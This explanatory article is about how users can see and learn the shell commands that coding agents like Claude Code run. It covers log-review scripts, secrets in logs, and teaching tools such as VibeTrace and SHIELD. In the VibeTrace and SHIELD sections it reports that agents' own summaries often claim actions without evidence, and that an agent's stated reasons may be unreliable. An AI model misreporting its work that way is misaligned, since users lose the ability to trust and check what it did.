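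Products differ in what they show by default. According to Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, Claude Code starts with the compact view, while Qwen Code, a similar agent, starts with the detailed one. Cursor collapses commands that run automatically. In *Uncompacting agent command execution*, on Cursor's forum, a user named rsb complained that seeing the output would have let them stop a run in time. A setting turns the collapsing off, but rsb hadn't found it among the many others.

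Anthropic has also shortened what Claude Code shows about the files it reads. *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that a line such as "Read 3 files" replaced the file names. Developers objected because they had used the names to catch mistakes early and interrupt the agent. Anthropic's lead for Claude Code defended the change as a way to keep attention on code changes and command output. That focus suits someone learning shell commands, but a user who wants to see whether the agent has opened `.env` now has to press an extra key.

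### Interviews with 12 agent users

Even a complete record can be hard to follow. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers, for 40 minutes each. Most reviewed the agent's work after it had finished, and some watched the individual steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

The users doubted the agent's own summaries, which often described actions without evidence that they had happened. They also complained that the logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, but not the earlier step that caused them. After a mistake, they could let the agent continue, which might spread the error, or start again and lose good work. They rarely saved the debugging methods they worked out along the way, so they had to repeat the same corrections.

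Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace in response. It draws a session as a chain of steps, with failures in red, and lets the user start a new branch from any step. In one case, a user saw three red steps in a long task that had failed to produce a web page. The first came from a limit on web searches and did no lasting harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it tried to put a whole document into one shell command, which was too long to run. In a plain log, these failures would have appeared as separate error messages among many successful steps.

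To test the display, the researchers gave 20 people ten recorded sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each. Everyone saw five sessions in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary terminal log of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace runs on. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and averaged 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the researchers wrote the questions for their own tool, and its design is best at finding failures.

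The test measured whether people understood a session while looking at it, not what they remembered later. VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into "skills", but these are written instructions for the agent. One of eight expert users who tried the system welcomed this because "I couldn't follow the trial and error inside the command line". The skills save the corrections for the agent to use, but that user may still be unable to follow the commands next time.

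### A weekly review

Anyone who used Claude Code during the week can collect its shell commands with a short script. The `jq` filter has the same shape as the one that picked failed tests out of a file:

```
find ~/.claude/projects -name '*.jsonl' -mtime -7 -exec cat {} + |
  jq -r 'select(.type == "assistant") | .message.content[]? |
    select(.name == "Bash") | .input.command' > ~/week.txt
```

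`find` selects the logs that changed in the past seven days, including those of subagents, and `cat` prints them. `jq` keeps the model's lines, goes through the pieces of each message, and prints the command from every call to the shell tool. The result goes into `week.txt` in the home folder, replacing last week's.

Anthropic warns that the log format is internal and can change with any release. Echo, in *Three Small CLI Tools I Built to Make Claude Code Feel Less*, describes similar scripts that break about once a quarter and take ten minutes to repair. If `week.txt` is empty after a busy week, the format has probably changed.

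The next line counts the commands by program:

```
tr '|;&' '\n\n\n' < ~/week.txt | awk 'NF {print $1}' | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

Agents often chain several programs together, so `tr` first replaces the characters that join them with line breaks. `awk` prints the first word of each line that isn't blank, `uniq -c` counts identical words once `sort` has grouped them, and the last `sort` puts the largest count first. For an invented week, part of the output might look like this:

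```
 212 git
  96 npm
  88 grep
  31 1
   6 jq
   4 tee
   2 select(.status
   1 du
```

The split is crude, so some entries are not command names. The `1` comes from `2>&1`, which sends error messages to the same place as normal output, and `select(.status` is part of a `jq` filter that the split cut in two. The counts are also approximate, because branching a session copies its log and a resumed session may include commands from an earlier week. This matters little for finding unfamiliar names.

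To pick out programs that appear for the first time, the user keeps a list of those seen before:

```
tr '|;&' '\n\n\n' < ~/week.txt | awk 'NF {print $1}' | sort -u > ~/programs.txt
touch ~/known.txt
comm -13 ~/known.txt ~/programs.txt
```

`touch` creates the list if it doesn't exist yet. `comm` compares two sorted files, and `-13` makes it print only the lines that are in the second file and not the first. In the first week, everything is new. After the review, this line adds the week's programs to the list:

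```
sort -u -o ~/known.txt ~/known.txt ~/programs.txt
```

The list records programs, so it would miss a new use of a familiar one. An agent's first `git bisect` would count as just another `git`. For programs with many subcommands, a separate search helps:

```
grep -oE 'git [a-z][a-z-]*' ~/week.txt | sort | uniq -c
```

Suppose the new names this week include `du` and `tee`. The user looks up how the agent used them, with `grep -wE 'du|tee' ~/week.txt`, and the results include these two lines:

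```
du -sh * | sort -h
npm test 2>&1 | tee test.log
```

The first command lists the size of each file and folder, with the largest last. It is worth studying because the user will want it the next time the disk is full. The second uses `tee` to show the test results on the screen and save them in `test.log`. It is worth studying because `tee` replaces the contents of an existing `test.log` without warning, unless the command includes `-a`. A user who has learned to look for `>` in a permission prompt could miss this, because `tee` writes to a file without needing `>`, and the `>` in `2>&1` doesn't write to a file.

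The review serves both purposes if the user chooses one command because it is useful and another because it could do damage. Taking each through the steps from noticing to using takes about fifteen minutes, or half an hour for both. Most weeks will have more than two candidates, and the others can wait until the agent uses them again. To make sure they reappear in next week's list, the user can delete their names from `known.txt`.

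### Secrets in the log

The logs are plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Anthropic's *Claude directory* warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a password, the log will contain those secrets. The extracted list is safer than the full log because it leaves out the output, but a command can itself contain a key, for example when `curl` logs in to a service. The user should keep `week.txt` out of any shared project and delete it after the review. Asking an agent to analyse the logs would send any secrets in them to the model again.

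Claude Code deletes logs after 30 days by default, but the setting `cleanupPeriodDays` can change this. Keeping logs longer gives the user more to study, but it also means an intruder could steal more. A weekly review needs only seven days of logs. Anthropic also suggests rules that stop the agent from reading files of passwords in the first place. Another setting stops Claude Code from writing logs at all, which removes the risk of leaking them but leaves the user without logs to review.

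### Terminal Tutor and SHIELD

In the weekly review, the user has to choose what to study and look up the explanations. Terminal Tutor, which Dahlgren tested for a week, explains commands while the agent works. *Building a CLI coding gym* describes it as a file of instructions for Claude Code and some Python scripts. The scripts record, across projects, which commands it has covered and which the user has mastered. Dahlgren has considered connecting it to Anki, a flashcard program that repeats questions at growing intervals. This would address a weakness of most teaching by agents, which is that it ends with the session.

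Mehra and colleagues designed SHIELD to teach without explaining everything. They argue that developers who accept changes they don't understand build up "knowledge debt", which they have to repay when they must work without the agent. They propose six principles for teaching during such work. The right-hand column of this table applies each one to the `tee` command:

| Principle | What it requires | For a shell command |
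|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Teach what the developer and agent have just dealt with | Explain this use of `tee`, not pipes in general |
| Grounded | Choose lessons using the agent's reasoning | Include why the agent wanted a saved copy |
| Ambient | Let the developer decide when to look | Put the lesson in a side panel |
| Selective | Teach only when there is something worth learning | Ignore the tenth `npm test` |
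| Adaptive | Fit the lesson to what the developer knows | Skip `tee` for someone who uses it |
| Closed-loop | Check whether the developer has learned it | Ask how to add to a file without replacing it |

SHIELD first instructs the coding agent to keep a running record, called telemetry. For each change to the code, the agent notes what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other AI agents then use this record. One identifies concepts in it, compares them with a map of what the developer knows, and drops those that are too simple or already familiar. It can fill in the map beforehand from code the developer wrote without AI.

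For a concept that remains, SHIELD queues a question that the developer can answer in their own words at any time. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson, follows it with a comprehension check, and updates the map. In an example from Mehra and colleagues, an agent changes a payment system to retry failed messages after increasingly long, randomly varied waits. The developer answers a question about the key idea, and SHIELD grades the answer partly right and writes a lesson on the rest.

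A prototype works with Claude Code inside VS Code. The researchers' colleagues at Accenture gave promising feedback on demonstrations, but there has been no user study yet. The comprehension check comes soon after the lesson, so passing it is weak evidence of lasting learning unless SHIELD asks again later. The agent also writes its own telemetry, and its stated reasons may be as unreliable as the summaries that VibeTrace's interviewees distrusted. A more basic problem for someone who wants to learn shell commands is that the telemetry covers only changes to code, so a command such as `du` would produce no lesson.

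### Explanations in Claude Code

Claude Code has two built-in styles that add teaching. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes the Explanatory style, in which the agent does the work as usual and adds blocks labelled "Insight", each with two or three points about the code or the project. The Learning style adds the same blocks and, when there is a real design decision to make, also leaves a few lines of code for the user to write. The agent then waits, so the user has to produce something rather than only read an explanation.

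Neither style sets out to teach the shell. Anthropic's *Explanatory Output Style*, a page for a plugin that does much the same as the first style, says its points concern the project's code and "not generic programming concepts". Users can write their own style, however. This one, saved as a file in `~/.claude/output-styles/`, would use the list from the weekly review:

```
---
name: Shell tutor
keep-coding-instructions: true
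---
When you use a shell program that is not listed in ~/known.txt,
explain what it does and what each option means.
```

A style is only an instruction, so the agent may sometimes leave a command unexplained. The style also doesn't apply to most subagents, whose commands the user will find only in the logs.

A newer feature, "You should know", which is off by default, is closer to SHIELD. Anthropic explains that a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time during longer tasks and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a compromise the main agent made without mentioning it. The user can ask to learn more, say they knew it already, or dismiss the note. Claude Code records what they marked as known and tells the second agent not to repeat it. Unlike SHIELD, it doesn't check whether the user understood, so someone who clicks "Understood" without having understood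 won't get that note again.

### When a user wants to learn

Agents could also teach because their developers train them to notice what a user wants. Anthropic trains its models with a long description of how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines helpfulness as more than following instructions or pleasing the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act from care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and to treat them as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

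These two aims could conflict when an agent runs an unfamiliar command. The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and a lesson would waste their time, but someone else may have said they want to improve their own skills. By this standard, an agent shouldn't lecture everyone about `tee`, but it should help a user who has asked to learn the shell, even if just finishing the task would be quicker.

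Most coding requests mention only the task, so a user who also wants to learn should tell the agent, preferably in a standing instruction. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend, so the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants but not of how often Claude teaches well.

### Whether people will read the explanations

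People may skip explanations just as they skip permission prompts, because explanations also repeat, look alike and arrive while the user is trying to finish something else. A user in a hurry has even less reason to read explanations than prompts, because the agent carries on regardless. The risk is greatest for a program that explains every command, as Terminal Tutor does. Mehra and colleagues defend their selective principle on the same grounds, arguing that developers learn to ignore a system that interrupts too often.

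Skipping an explanation, though, does much less harm than approving a command unread. Someone who reads only one note in fifty still learns something, but someone who approves a single dangerous command unread may lose their files. Teaching can therefore work at a level of attention that would make manual approval nearly useless. The tool can also choose when to show an explanation, whereas it has to show a prompt whenever a command needs permission. People are also more likely to read when they have a question. The eight experts who tried VibeTrace looked for the step that interested them instead of reading whole sessions.

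Explanations have drawbacks even when the user ignores them. Anthropic notes that the Explanatory and Learning styles produce longer responses, which cost more. When the user approves commands manually, the extra text could also make a dangerous command harder to spot. That is a reason to keep lessons in a side panel or leave them for the log.

But a side panel is easy to leave closed, so two of SHIELD's principles conflict. The ambient principle lets developers answer questions when they like, while the closed-loop principle depends on their answers. If they never open the queue, SHIELD can't measure what they have learned. Making the questions compulsory would solve this but bring back the interruption. The Learning style includes that interruption, which may suit a student better than someone with a deadline.

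There is little evidence on how many people keep reading after the novelty wears off. Anthropic lists 64,377 installations of its explanatory plugin, so many people were curious, but the count doesn't measure how many read what it writes. The weekly review also depends on willpower. Once a month, users can check whether it is working by trying to type the eight commands they studied without looking them up.
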